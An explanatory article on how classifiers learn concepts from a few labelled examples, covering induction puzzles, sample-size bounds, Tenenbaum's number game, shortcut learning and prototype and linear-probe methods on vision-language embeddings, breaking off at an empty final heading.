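# Learning concepts from a few labelled examples, and what classifiers pick up beyond the stated rules

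## What is it to learn a concept from a few labelled examples?

Few-shot learning is the part of machine learning that deals with teaching a program a new concept from a few examples, usually between one and twenty of each kind. The program is a classifier, which takes in a case, such as a photograph, and labels it by kind. It learns from correctly labelled cases, without being given a definition of the concept, and then labels new ones. This is useful when people can recognise a thing more easily than they can define it. But it is hard to know what the classifier has learned, because nobody wrote the rule it follows.

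Suppose a person wants a classifier to find pictures of "gourmet tuna" on the web. *Agile Modeling* (Stretcu, Vendrow and colleagues, 2023) uses this example for concepts on which people disagree. She goes through twenty photographs and marks each one yes or no. She marks seared tuna with sesame and sashimi as yes, and canned tuna and a tuna sandwich as no, although another person might count a well-made sandwich. The classifier then has to sort pictures without her.

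### The basic terms

In this field, a concept is a way of sorting cases into those that belong and those that do not. Philosophers have used the word in other ways, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005) gives the main options as mental representations, abstract objects and abilities. The last is closest to the usage here. On that view, having the concept "cat" might amount to being able to tell cats from non-cats and to draw certain inferences about cats. Machine learning is mostly concerned with the first of these abilities. For example, a classifier can identify tuna without any information that tuna swim or that people eat them.

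A labelled example is a case marked as fitting the concept or not. The twenty marked photographs are the support set, the only labelled examples of the new concept that the learner gets. A query is a new photograph that the learner must then judge.

Researchers describe the size of such a task as "n-way k-shot", where n is the number of classes to choose between and k is the number of labelled examples of each. *Are We Really Doing Few-Shot Learning?* (Galan-Cuenca, Saval-Calvo and Gallego, 2026) lists 5-way 1-shot as one of the standard settings. In such a task, the learner might get one labelled photograph each of a tuna, a salmon, a cod, a mackerel and a herring, and have to assign every query to one of the five. Random guessing is right one time in five. The gourmet tuna task, with ten yes pictures and ten no pictures, is 2-way 10-shot. Each of the five fish has its own look, but "not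 gourmet tuna" includes things as different as sandwiches, live fish and bicycles. Ten pictures cannot represent all of that, so it matters a good deal which ones the teacher picks.

A hypothesis is one candidate rule the learner could adopt for the concept. *What Makes a Gavagai?* (Ogata, Nishimura and Nakashima, 2026) treats a picture as a set of visual attributes and a hypothesis as any non-empty selection from that set; a new picture belongs if it has every attribute in the selection. Suppose that one yes picture shows seared fish, sesame seeds, chopsticks and a black plate. "Seared fish", "seared fish with sesame seeds" and "black plate" are all hypotheses, and with four attributes this one picture allows 2⁴ − 1 = 15 of them. A no picture of a sandwich on a black plate would rule out "black plate" as the whole rule. In a trained network, by contrast, a hypothesis is a setting of a great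 many numerical weights, and most such settings have no obvious description in words.

A program receives a photograph as a grid of pixel values, and two pictures of the same dish can differ in nearly every pixel. Few-shot classifiers therefore usually work on an embedding, which is the list of numbers a trained network uses to represents a case, with similar cases placed close together. The network learns to do this in pretraining, which is earlier training on a large body of other data. *The Search for Squawk* (Dumoulin, Stretcu and colleagues, 2025) uses this method for animal sounds. Its network, pretrained on birdsong from around the world, turns every five seconds of audio into 1,280 numbers and then stays fixed. A much simpler classifier learns from the labelled examples, and it only has to find a boundary in that space of numbers between the wanted sound and the rest.

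"A few examples" means a few examples of the new concept, on top of a great deal of earlier data about other things. Researchers disagree about how different those other things should be. In the usual benchmarks, they pretrain on some classes from a collection, such as certain bird species in a set of photographs, and test on the rest. Galan-Cuenca and colleagues object that this is hardly learning from scarce data, because someone who needs a classifier for a rare kind of case seldom has a large labelled collection of similar cases.

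To find out whether the learning worked, the tuna enthusiast labels more photographs and keeps them out of the training. Accuracy on held-out cases is the share of these photographs on which the classifier agrees with her. Accuracy can be misleading when one label is much more common than the other. If a tenth of the held-out photographs show gourmet tuna, a program that always answers no has an accuracy of 90%. Many researchers therefore report the AUC instead, which is the chance that the classifier scores a random positive case above a random negative one. A perfect ranking has an AUC of 1, while guessing and always answering no both have an AUC of 0.5.

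Held-out cases normally come from the same source as the training cases, because the standard practice is to split one collection at random. *A Theory of the Learnable* (Valiant, 1984), a founding work of the mathematical theory of learning, builds the same assumption into its definition. The learner receives positive examples drawn at random from a fixed distribution, which can be any distribution. A class of concepts is learnable if some procedure, with probability at least 1 − 1/h, produces a program that never accepts a negative case and misses positive cases with a total probability of at most 1/h. With h = 100, the procedure must succeed at least 99 times in 100, where success includes missing at most 1% of the positive cases. The number of steps may grow only polynomially with h, the number of variables and the size of the program to be learned. Valiant also allows a version with errors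 in both directions. The 1% is measured on the distribution that supplied the examples, so the definition guarantees nothing about cases from any other source.

### Teaching by rule and teaching by example

Instead of marking pictures, a person can write the rule down. *Modeling Collaborator* (Toubal, Avinash and colleagues, 2024) defines this concept as fancy or elegant dishes that contain tuna. The definition includes sushi, sashimi, seared tuna and a fancy ahi tuna salad, and excludes canned tuna, tuna sandwiches and photographs of the fish itself. A programmer no longer has to turn such a definition into code, because a vision-language model takes images and text together and answers in text, so it can use the definition directly as an instruction. The paper's system adds a step in which a language model breaks the rule into small questions (does the image contain food, is the food tuna,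 is it a tuna steak) and a vision-language model answers them for each picture.

A stated rule, meaning a written definition or guideline, is useful because anyone can read it, dispute it and change a clause. But the definition of "gourmet tuna" relies on the words "fancy" and "elegant", which are the difficult part of the concept, and it doesn't explain them. Its exclusions are also blunter than most people's judgement. For example, it excludes expensive canned tuna belly, even when beautifully served, and whoever wrote the definition may or may not agree with that result.

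Many concepts are as hard to define as tuna. On the classical theory in philosophy, a concept has a definition made up of conditions that are each necessary and together sufficient. The stock example is "bachelor", defined as an unmarried man. But few successful definitions have ever been given, according to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (1998). Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) make a similar point about engineering in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They argue that for complex problems, people mostly cannot formalise the solution they want, so they need machine learning to estimate it from examples.

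Valiant counted a program as learned if the machine acquired it by any means other than explicit programming. He thought machine learning would matter most for skills like recognising a table, which people can do without being able to say how. He also saw that a teacher who may choose the examples and their order could use two of them as 0 and 1 and spell out the whole program in binary. His protocol therefore supplies examples at random, and lets the learner ask about further cases of its own choosing. Ordinary teaching lies somewhere between explicit programming and this kind of learning, and Valiant regarded many familiar ways of learning as hybrids of the two. For example, when the tuna enthusiast chooses to include a sandwich among the pictures she labels "no", her choice passes on part of her rule.

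People turn to examples partly because some concepts are hard to define and partly because data are scarce. Ogata and colleagues mention newly discovered species, rare visual findings and the unfamiliar objects that robots encounter. Galan-Cuenca and colleagues add fraud, where confirmed cases are few, and medical images, where diseased cases may be rare and annotation is scarce. In these settings, a few examples may be all that is available. Both reasons apply to the wildlife recordings of Dumoulin and colleagues. Public archives held almost no sound from the birds of remote Christmas Island. On Indonesian coral reefs, the ecologists wanted to count certain sounds without knowing which animals made them. Such a sound is hard to define by its source, but one can play a clip and ask for more like it.

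A teacher's concept often changes during labelling, although teaching by example assumes that it stays fixed. *Agile Deliberation* (Wang, Stretcu and colleagues, 2025) starts from the observation that people tend to begin with a vague idea and work out what they mean as they judge borderline cases. Someone collecting pictures of healthy food has to decide whether a salad with creamy dressing counts, and a label from before that decision may contradict one from after it. The system uses the person's verdicts and comments to revise a written definition, so the stated rule comes at least partly from the examples. A vision-language model then uses that definition as its instruction.

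### What "beyond the stated rules" can mean

The intended rule, as distinct from the stated rule, is the one people want the learner to follow, whether or not anyone has written it down. If a tuna classifier does well on held-out photographs, and better than anyone could by applying the written definition, it has picked up something beyond the stated rule. "Something beyond the stated rule" covers three quite different situations.

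In one case, the teacher is a sushi chef who sees at a glance which plates are good. She sorts them consistently from day to day, but when asked how, she can only say that the fish looks right. This is tacit knowledge, skill in telling cases apart that its owner has not put, or cannot put, into words. Her labels still reflect it, so a classifier may recover from them a distinction she already makes but has not stated.

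A classifier might also draw a real distinction that the expert does not. Suppose the labels come from the kitchen's records of which fish the cooks had frozen, and the chef can only guess from the photographs. If freezing changes the flesh slightly in a way that shows up in the photographs, a classifier may be able to sort them when she can't. The labels have to come from a source other than the chef, because if we had only her verdicts, we would have no grounds for calling the classifier right where it disagreed with her.

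Or the classifier may be relying on the crockery. If restaurants with good tuna tend to serve it on black slate, a classifier can do well by detecting the slate and ignoring the fish. Geirhos and colleagues call such a cue a shortcut. It works on the training data, and on test data like it, but is not part of the intended rule. The distinction between a shortcut and the effect of freezing is not as sharp as one might like, because the slate is really in the picture and, in these restaurants, really does go with good tuna. Someone looking for expensive restaurants might even find the cue useful. It is a shortcut here because this teacher cares about the food, and the cue fails when the same food is served on a different plate. Outside records do not remove the problem either, since a kitchen might serve its unfrozen fish on slate and the rest on china.

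A good test score does not show which of the three has happened. In a toy example from Geirhos and colleagues, a learner must tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars are always at the top right or bottom left, the moons are always at the top left or bottom right, and the stars are larger. Sorting the pictures by shape, by number of white pixels or by location gives the right answers in training. Each rule also gives the right answers on held-out pictures made in the same way. Making more of these pictures does not help, because size and location still match shape in every one.

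This situation is an example of underspecification. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, use the term for any training procedure that could return many different classifiers with equally good held-out scores. They compare it to a set of equations with too many unknowns. For example, x + y = 10 holds for 3 and 7 and for 9 and 1, so checking the sum again will not show which pair somebody had in mind. Likewise, testing the tuna classifier on another thousand photographs from the same restaurants would not show which rule it had learned. Photographs of good sashimi on a paper plate, or of a canned-tuna sandwich on slate, could separate the possible rules, as a second equation could separate the pairs.

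## Why do a few examples not settle which concept is meant?

Any set of labelled examples fits more than one rule. This is a matter of logic, so it holds however good the learner is. The philosophers W. V. O. Quine and Nelson Goodman gave the two best-known versions of this point.

### Gavagai and grue

Quine imagined a translator among people whose language she does not know. A rabbit runs past, a speaker says "Gavagai", and she writes down "rabbit". She can test this by pointing at other things and asking "Gavagai?" The speaker will agree for a rabbit of another colour and disagree for an owl. But "undetached rabbit part" passes every such test too, because wherever there is a rabbit there is also a rabbit's ear. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* stresses that Quine held there is no fact about which translation is right,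 not merely that the translator cannot find it out. In a passage of *Word and Object* (1960) that appears in Sacramento State's *Quine's Argument Against the Idea of Linguistic Rules and/or Knowledge*, Quine says she chooses "rabbit" because she assumes the speaker resembles her, with a short word for rabbits and none for their parts.

The extreme case doesn't matter for a program that only sorts photographs. "Rabbit" and "undetached rabbit part" apply to exactly the same photographs, so they are one concept if a concept is just a way of sorting cases. The troublesome rivals are those that apply to different photographs, such as "rabbit", "animal" and "thing that runs away". The owl rules out "animal", and a sleeping rabbit would rule out "thing that runs away". Ogata and colleagues had this milder problem in mind when they named a test of vision-language models the Gavagai Benchmark.

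In Goodman's puzzle, the competing rules give different answers only for cases that nobody has seen yet. A thing is "grue" if it is green and someone examines it before some future time t, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before t. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue, so "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" fit the observations equally well. But the second rule implies that an emerald first examined after t will be blue.

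The definition of "grue" mentions a date, but that doesn't show that "grue" is a less natural word than "green". Goodman's argument, as given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman*, uses a second word, "bleen", which means blue before t and green otherwise. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" as the basic colour words would have to mention t to define "green", so the form of the two languages doesn't show which has the natural words. Goodman's own solution was that people prefer "green" because it is entrenched, meaning that they have used it in far more predictions in the past. This doesn't prove that the preference is a good one.

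The translator and the gemologist both bring what machine learning calls an inductive bias, which is whatever makes a learner prefer one hypothesis to another that fits the examples equally well. A small example shows why a learner needs one.

### Striking out hypotheses

Suppose a picture labelled "yes" has three attributes: tuna, sesame seeds and a black plate. If a hypothesis is any non-empty set of attributes that a picture must have, these three attributes give seven hypotheses. A picture labelled "no" rules out every hypothesis whose required attributes are all in the picture, since that hypothesis would wrongly accept it. The teacher now labels two pictures "no": a tuna sandwich on a black plate and a sesame bagel on a black plate.

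| Attributes required | Tuna sandwich, black plate | Sesame bagel, black plate | Still possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| tuna | struck out | | no |
| sesame | | struck out | no |
| black plate | struck out | struck out | no |
| tuna, sesame | | | yes |
| tuna, black plate | struck out | | no |
| sesame, black plate | | struck out | no |
| tuna, sesame, black plate | | | yes |

Two hypotheses are left. Both reject a picture of plain tuna, so the learner can label it without knowing which hypothesis is right, but they disagree about sesame tuna on a white plate. Another picture labelled "no" cannot rule out the longest hypothesis, because a picture that did so would need all three attributes and would then match the "yes" picture exactly. A second "yes" picture, showing sesame tuna on a different plate, would rule it out.

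The learner eliminated candidates quickly because the list was short. If it had considered only single attributes, as Ogata and colleagues assume for their synthetic images, the tuna sandwich would have left only "sesame". The bagel would then have ruled that out too, showing that the assumption was false.

Suppose instead that the learner considers every possible rule, including "tuna or sesame but never both" and rules with no pattern at all. Three yes/no attributes make eight kinds of picture, which can be sorted into yes and no in 2⁸ = 256 ways. The three labelled examples are consistent with 2⁵ = 32 of these rules. For each of the five unseen kinds, 16 of the remaining rules give a yes and 16 give a no, so the learner has no grounds for choosing either label.

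### How many examples would be enough?

For a finite list of hypotheses there is a standard answer, which slides from the Vrije Universiteit Brussel credit to Haussler (1988):

m ≥ (1/ε)(ln|H| + ln(1/δ))

Here m is the number of labelled examples, drawn at random from the same source as the later queries. H is the set of hypotheses the learner considers, |H| is its size, and ln is the natural logarithm. The user chooses ε, the error rate she will tolerate on new cases, and δ, the risk she will accept of an unlucky sample. According to lecture notes from Princeton University, when m is this large and the learner finds a hypothesis that fits all the examples, that hypothesis has an error rate of at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ.

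A rule with an error rate above ε gets a random example right with probability less than 1 − ε, so it gets all m right with probability less than (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is at most e^(−εm). There are at most |H| such rules, so the chance that at least one of them gets all m right is less than |H|e^(−εm). Requiring this bound to be at most δ gives the formula.

The first case is simple conjunctions, such as "tuna, and no bread", over ten yes/no attributes, with ε and δ both set to 0.05. Each attribute can be required, forbidden or ignored, so there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 conjunctions. The logarithm of that is about 11.0, ln(1/0.05) is about 3.0, and 20 times their sum is 280 examples. Slides from the University of Wisconsin–Madison give 312 for the same case with δ = 0.01, so cutting the risk to a fifth requires only 32 more examples. With 100 attributes and δ still at 0.01, the figure is 2,290. The number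 of hypotheses grows from about 59,000 to a 48-digit number, but the calculation uses only its logarithm.

Ten attributes make 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible cases, so there are 2¹⁰²⁴ possible rules if the rules can be arbitrary. The natural logarithm of that number is about 710, and the formula gives a sample size of 14,256 examples, nearly fourteen times the number of possible cases.

The formula behind that absurd figure gives a sufficient number of examples, but it doesn't show that fewer would fail. As Wortman Vaughan (2011) states the theorem, it holds for any distribution of cases and any target rule, so the number has to cover the worst combination. It can be a substantial overestimate, according to slides from Montana State University. For instance, if all 1,024 cases were equally common, about 3,070 random draws would on average show the learner 95% of them, and it could simply remember the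 answers. The two lists still differ, because a label on one picture bears on many others when the rule must be a conjunction, but on none when the rule can be arbitrary, so the learner then has to see nearly every case.

The same arithmetic is discouraging for few-shot learning. Suppose a single rule, fixed in advance, is wrong on 5% of cases. It will still get all twenty random examples right about 36% of the time, and getting that chance below 5% takes 59 examples. A support set of twenty random pictures is therefore too small to verify even one ready-made rule to this standard, let alone to choose one from thousands. Any justified confidence in a few-shot learner must come mostly from something other than the examples.

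The formula assumes random examples, but a teacher who chooses them can manage with far fewer. The teacher can start with a picture labelled "yes" and change its ten attributes one at a time, keeping the other nine as they were. If the concept is a conjunction, each change that turns the answer to "no" reveals an attribute that matters, and the eleven labels identify the rule exactly. This works only if the learner knows that the rule is a conjunction and someone can produce pictures that differ in just one attribute.

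### Learning from yes pictures alone

People often learn a word from a few examples, with no counterexamples. In the toy case above, positive examples alone would have ruled out none of the seven hypotheses. In *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning* (1999), the psychologist Joshua Tenenbaum used a guessing game to study how people learn this way. A computer program accepts some of the numbers up to 100. The player sees one or more randomly chosen numbers that the program accepts, then rates how likely it is to accept others.

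Eight people played. After seeing only 16, they rated most numbers fairly similarly, with 8 a little above 9 and 17 a little above 87. After 16, 8, 2 and 64, they rated powers of two nearly 1 and other numbers nearly 0. After 16, 23, 19 and 20, they accepted numbers in that region and grew doubtful about numbers two or three steps outside it. The examples did not logically require any of these ratings. For instance, 16, 8, 2 and 64 also fit "even numbers" and "numbers under 80".

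Tenenbaum's explanation is that picking four even numbers at random and getting only powers of two would be a strange coincidence. If the program accepts all 50 even numbers up to 100, the chance of drawing these four, in this order and with repeats allowed, is (1/50)⁴. If it accepts only the six powers of two (2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64), the chance is (1/6)⁴, which is about 4,800 times higher. After the first number, it was only about 8 times higher. Tenenbaum calls this the size principle. Among hypotheses that fit the examples, each new example makes smaller ones more probable relative to larger ones, and this advantage grows exponentially with the number of examples.

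His model starts from a list of 5,083 hypotheses. Some are mathematical (odd numbers, multiples of small numbers, numbers with the same last digit), and the rest are intervals, such as all numbers from 16 to 23. Each has a prior, which is its probability before any examples. The model multiplies the prior by the likelihood, the chance of drawing these examples if the hypothesis is true, to get each hypothesis's probability given the examples. It then predicts whether a new number belongs to the concept by adding up the probabilities of all the hypotheses that include that number. This accounts for the soft edges around 16, 23, 19 and 20. The interval from 15 to 24 has ten members and the interval from 16 to 23 has eight, so after four examples the likelihood of the wider interval is lower by a factor of only 2.4, and many intervals of similar size still affect the prediction.

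The size principle alone can't settle which concept is meant, though. The hypothesis "powers of two except 4 and 32" has four members, all of them already seen, so the principle favours it over "powers of two" by (6/4)⁴, or about 5 to 1. Taken alone, the principle always favours the bare list of examples over any rule that goes beyond them. Tenenbaum mentions the "except 4 and 32" hypothesis as logically possible but psychologically implausible, and his model leaves it off the list of hypotheses. Goodman's problem is therefore handled by the person who drew up the list, who left out gerrymandered concepts because they seemed unnatural.

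On Tenenbaum's own data, the model accounted for 91% of the variation in people's ratings (R² = 0.91), against 74% for a version without the size principle and 47% for one that always picks the smallest hypothesis. The results were less favourable when Bazigaran and Sohn (2025), in *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models*, used a much larger public collection of human answers, covering 255 sets of numbers. They scored the mismatch between model and people from 0 to 1. The standard model scored 0.36, or 0.30 after they tuned its preference for mathematical rules, and the version without the size principle scored 0.33. Versions that used only a single best hypothesis did far worse, at 0.60 and above. So the voting looks well supported, but the size principle makes less difference to the fit than the original experiment suggested. Some of the 255 sets contain just one number,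 and the principle has little effect on those.

The list of hypotheses is also a weak spot. Lake, Jagadish and Jiang (2026), in *More accurate behavioral predictions with hybrid Bayesian-connectionist models*, trained a neural network to imitate Tenenbaum's model and then tuned it on people's actual answers. On sets of numbers it had not seen, the network's predictions correlated with human answers at 0.81, compared with 0.66 for the original model. A network tuned on the human answers alone, without the imitation stage, reached 0.54. So the model's assumptions helped, but some of them were wrong. Given 66 and 78, for example, Tenenbaum's model puts more than half its weight on "multiples of 6", a rule that people mostly miss or don't find compelling.

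A different learner can infer another concept from the same number. When Bazigaran and Sohn gave OpenAI's language model o1-mini a single number as an example, it tended to accept that number and hardly any others.

### Where the list of hypotheses comes from

Nobody can write out a list of candidate rules by hand for every subject, so Goodman, Tenenbaum and colleagues, in *A Rational Analysis of Rule-based Concept Learning*, generate one from a grammar. (The first author is the psychologist Noah Goodman, not the philosopher of "grue".) The grammar combines basic features with "and", "or" and "not" into rules of any length. Each step in building a rule has a probability, so a rule's prior probability falls roughly exponentially with the number of symbols in it. The model also allows a small chance that any example is an outlier to be ignored. A short rule that misclassifies one example can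 therefore be more probable than a long one that classifies them all correctly. The model's predictions agreed well with human judgements in several classic experiments, though Lake and colleagues again improved on a model of this family by tuning a network on people's answers.

A preference for short rules favours "green" over "grue" only if the grammar has "green" and "blue" among its basic features. "Green" is then one symbol, while "grue" has to be written as "green if examined before t, otherwise blue". If the basic features are "grue" and "bleen" instead, "green" becomes the longer rule. *Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language* (2023) takes advantage of this dependence on vocabulary by using ordinary English. Codex, a language model trained on source code, proposes hypotheses for the number game as English phrases and also translates them into code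 that lists the matching numbers. Between 50 and 100 proposals were enough for a decent fit to human answers. One could see this as an implementation of Goodman's entrenchment, because the phrases that Codex proposes readily are the ones people have used before.

### What if the examples are not a fair sample?

The arithmetic for 16, 8, 2 and 64 depends on the numbers having been drawn at random from inside the concept, which psychologists call strong sampling. If a friend instead thinks of four numbers without knowing the rule, and the program happens to accept them all, the choice of numbers carries no information about the rule. Every hypothesis that contains all four numbers then predicts four acceptances with certainty. The ratio of 4,800 to 1 becomes 1 to 1, so only the priors distinguish "even numbers" from "powers of two".

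People are partly sensitive to the difference. Fernbach (2006), in *Sampling Assumptions and the Size Principle in Property Induction*, found that people followed the size principle more often when he made strong sampling explicit, but still not consistently.

The assumption can be very useful for pictures. In *Visual Concept Learning*, Jia, Abbott and colleagues gave a program five photographs of an unnamed concept and asked which of twenty others belonged. Five Dalmatians are also five dogs and five animals, and without negative examples an ordinary classifier has no basis for choosing among these levels. The program first estimated what each photograph showed, then applied the size principle to a tree of categories, measuring each category by the number of kinds under it. Its answers were closer to those of human volunteers than the answers of the standard vision systems of the time were.

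The same reasoning, applied correctly, can also lead to the wrong concept if the learner has a false belief about where the pictures came from. Suppose one in ten pictures of gourmet tuna shows a black plate, but the teacher's ten yes pictures all come from a restaurant that uses only black plates. "Gourmet tuna on a black plate" is a tenth the size of "gourmet tuna", so the size principle favours it by 10¹⁰, or ten billion to one. More pictures from that restaurant would make the learner more confident in the wrong concept.

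The AI safety researcher Jessica Taylor has doubts about the assumption for related reasons. In *Learning a concept using only positive examples*, she considers looking for a simple set of good cases and treating the examples as uniform draws from it, but judges that this assumes too much about the sampling. Her own proposal aims only to pick out cases that are safely ordinary, without settling every borderline case.

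Taylor's example is a machine that learns a distribution over natural burritos, then assembles new ones atom by atom. Any method of making burritos also has a distribution, and Taylor measures how far it departs from the natural one in "bits of unnaturalness", the base-2 logarithm of the largest factor by which the method raises any burrito's probability. If a method has k bits, no burrito is more than 2ᵏ times as likely as it is in nature, so the expected harm is at most 2ᵏ times that from natural burritos, whatever the harm consists of. A machine that samples from the natural distribution but can print only one in a thousand of the results has about ten bits.

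The guarantee is attractive because it doesn't require anyone to say what makes a burrito bad. But Taylor acknowledges that any new way of making burritos will give results that were improbable before. Most of these will be harmless, but the measure can't distinguish them from the dangerous ones, so the machine might end up able to make only near-copies. A long run of burritos may also be very unnatural as a whole even when each one is nearly normal.

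### More classes than examples

So far each example has carried a single yes or no, but an example can carry more. In *'Less Than One'-Shot Learning*, Sucholutsky and Schonlau (2020) imagine an alien zoologist who has to catch a unicorn. There are no photographs of unicorns, so the alien's hosts show it pictures of a horse and a rhinoceros and explain that a unicorn is something in between, which teaches it three animals from two pictures.

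Sucholutsky and Schonlau replace the usual label with a soft label, which gives an example's degree of membership in each of several classes. Suppose one example lies at 0 on a line and has the label (3/5, 2/5, 0) for classes A, B and C, while another lies at 3 and has the label (0, 2/5, 3/5). A new point is classified by dividing each label by the distance to its example, adding the results, and choosing the class with the largest total. At the midpoint, 1.5, A and C each get 0.4, while B gets 0.53 because both labels contribute to it. The closer example has more weight, so points near 0 are classified as A and points near 3 as C. The boundaries fall at 1 and 2, so points in the middle third are classified as B although neither example has B as its main class. Sucholutsky and Schonlau prove that two examples with suitable labels can separate any finite number of classes.

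Malaviya, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2022) note in *Can Humans Do Less-Than-One-Shot Learning?* that the theorem requires all the classes to lie roughly along one line, as the unicorn does between the horse and the rhinoceros. Someone also has to know the right fractions. Sucholutsky and Schonlau had earlier trained a network to recognise all ten handwritten digits, with over 90% accuracy, from five artificial images with soft labels. But they computed those images from a full training set, so the network was still using all that data in compressed form.

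Malaviya and colleagues tried the idea on 70 people. Each person saw two stick-figure dinosaurs, labelled with their percentages of ancestry from three unknown species, and then assigned further dinosaurs to the species. People given the same percentages agreed with one another 68% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from guessing. This is evidence that they used the labels in a shared, systematic way. The 68% measures agreement rather than accuracy, because nobody had defined the three species beyond the percentages.

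Another approach is to describe each example in several ways at once. In *Learning a Doubly-Exponential Number of Concepts From Few Examples*, Sucholutsky, Zhao and colleagues taught people eight invented words using four drawings of aliens. "Zorp", for instance, applied to the third and fourth aliens, which had round bodies, but not to the first two. A word can either apply or not apply to each drawing, which gives 2⁴ = 16 possible patterns. A pattern and its reverse mark the same contrast, so four drawings can distinguish at most eight features, which combine into 2⁸ = 256 kinds of alien. The 48 people who learned the words one at a time got 65% of the meanings right. Afterwards they labelled new aliens correctly on all eight words 40% of the time, compared with 20% for people who had skipped that stage.

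"256 concepts from four examples" is a fair description of the design, but the count of examples is misleading. Each drawing came with eight labels, so the learners had 32 in all, and they assumed without being told that the features could combine freely. One word, "yolm", applied to all four aliens, so the labels could not distinguish it from a word meaning "alien" or "drawing". Even so, 23 of the 48 learners worked out that it meant a solid tip on the right antenna. Sucholutsky, Zhao and colleagues suggest that these people expected the word to resemble the other seven and to be worth teaching.

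## How do current classifiers learn from so few examples?

Most few-shot classifiers learn little from the few examples. Pretraining has already produced an embedding space in which similar cases lie close together, so the classifier only needs the examples to identify which region the new concept occupies. The methods differ mainly in how they define that region.

### Nearest neighbours and class averages

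A real embedding has hundreds or thousands of numbers per case, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose a network turns each photograph into a point on a plane. Three photographs of class A land at (1, 0), (2, 1) and (3, 2), and three of class B land at (6, 5), (7, 5) and (8, 5). The query lands at (4, 3).

The nearest-neighbour rule copies the label of the closest labelled example. The squared distance from the query to the A example (3, 2) is 1² + 1² = 2, while the closest B example, (6, 5), is at 2² + 2² = 8, so the answer is A. A variant takes a vote among the k closest examples. With k = 3, these are (3, 2), (2, 1) and (6, 5), and A wins by two to one. The method needs no training beyond the embedding, because the program only stores the examples. *Image Recognition with Vision and Language Embeddings of VLMs* (2025) applies it to the embedding of SigLIP 2, an encoder for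 images and text, and reports that accuracy kept rising with the number of stored images per class, up to all the images available.

With so few stored examples, a single odd or mislabelled one can decide the answer. Averaging the examples of each class reduces that risk. The A examples average to (2, 1) and the B examples to (7, 5). The query's squared distance is 2² + 2² = 8 from the A average and 3² + 2² = 13 from the B average, so the answer is again A.

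Snell, Swersky and Zemel (2017), in *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning*, built a widely used method on this idea. They call the average of a class its prototype and turn the distances into probabilities:

c_k = (1/n_k) Σ f(xᵢ), summing over the n_k support examples of class k

p(k | x) = exp(−‖f(x) − c_k‖²) / Σⱼ exp(−‖f(x) − cⱼ‖²)

Here f is the network that computes the embedding, c_k is the prototype of class k, and the sum in the denominator runs over all the classes. For the query above, the probability of A is e⁻⁸/(e⁻⁸ + e⁻¹³) = 1/(1 + e⁻⁵), or about 0.993. The probability depends only on the difference between the squared distances, which changes with the scale of the embedding. If the network halved every coordinate, the difference would shrink from 5 to 1.25 and the probability would fall to 0.78 for the same picture and examples. So 0.993 means a 99.3% chance of being right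 only if training has set the scale to make it so.

An average also represents a class well only if its examples form a single cluster. Pictures of sashimi and seared tuna may well do so, but the average of a sandwich, a live fish and a bicycle resembles none of them, and a new picture of a bicycle could easily lie closer to the prototype of "gourmet tuna" than to that average. The nearest-neighbour rule works better for such a class, as long as one of the examples is a bicycle.

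### A linear classifier on a frozen network

A classifier that compares distances to two averages separates the classes with a straight line. For a point (x, y), the squared distance to (7, 5) minus the squared distance to (2, 1) is 69 − 10x − 8y. The classifier answers A when this is positive, so its boundary is the line 10x + 8y = 69, which crosses the segment between the two averages at its midpoint and at a right angle. In an embedding with more dimensions, the boundary is a flat surface.

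A linear probe also draws a flat boundary, but it chooses the weights (here 10 and 8) by fitting the labels instead of calculating them from the averages. The network that computes the embedding stays frozen, as it did for the animal sounds. Fitting can account for patterns that are lost in the averages, such as a class whose examples form a long, thin cluster. But with a thousand numbers per picture and only ten pictures, infinitely many boundaries separate the examples perfectly, so the probe needs an inductive bias, usually a penalty for large weights or for weights far from an initial guess.

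For pictures, the names of the classes can supply that guess. CLIP, a network from OpenAI, learned from pairs of images and captions to place a picture close to a text that describes it. One can therefore classify a photograph by comparing it with the embeddings of "a photo of a tuna" and "a photo of a salmon", without any labelled images. Researchers call this zero-shot classification. Bensaid, Ben Ayed and colleagues (2026), in *Text Is Just Another Shot in Vision-Language Models*, treat a class name as if it were a certain number of extra examples. If n images of a class have the average x̄ and its name has the embedding t, their best estimate of the centre of the class is

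(n x̄ + κ t) / (n + κ), where κ = σ²/τ².

The spread of the images around their centre is σ², and τ² measures how far the name tends to lie from that centre. When the images are widely scattered and the name tends to lie near their centre, κ is large and the name counts as much as many images. On validation data, the best κ was 4 for CLIP and 8 for PE-Core-L, a newer encoder of the same general kind. With κ = 8, the name gets 8/9 of the weight when there is one labelled image and a third when there are sixteen.

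Their classifier is a linear probe that uses each class name both as an extra training example and as the initial guess. They tested it on the eleven standard datasets for this work, which cover aircraft, cars, pets, flowers, food, textures, satellite images and the thousand categories of ImageNet, among others. The table shows the average accuracy in per cent by number of labelled images per class.

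| Encoder and method | No images | 1 image | 4 images | 16 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, plain linear probe | | 45.8 | 68.0 | 78.8 |
| CLIP, probe with class names | 65.3 | 71.1 | 76.5 | 81.4 |
| DINOv3, linear probe without names | | 62.0 | 78.9 | 86.2 |
| PE-Core-L, probe with class names | 83.8 | 87.1 | 89.4 | 91.4 |

The choice of encoder matters more than the choice of method. Replacing CLIP with PE-Core-L while keeping the same probe adds 16 points with one image per class and 10 with sixteen. Bensaid and colleagues also ran earlier, often more elaborate methods on the PE-Core-L embedding, and these scored between 88.6% and 91.0% with sixteen images per class. Their own probe trains in a tenth of a second on a typical dataset once the embeddings are ready.

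The third row of the table is probably the best guide for a personal concept such as "gourmet tuna". It shows DINOv3, which learned from images alone and gets no help from names. DINOv3 is weak with one example but overtakes CLIP by the fourth, even when CLIP has the names. The 87.1% in the last row may be less relevant to a teacher whose concept has no established name, or whose idea of "gourmet" differs from the usual one.

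### Training on many small tasks

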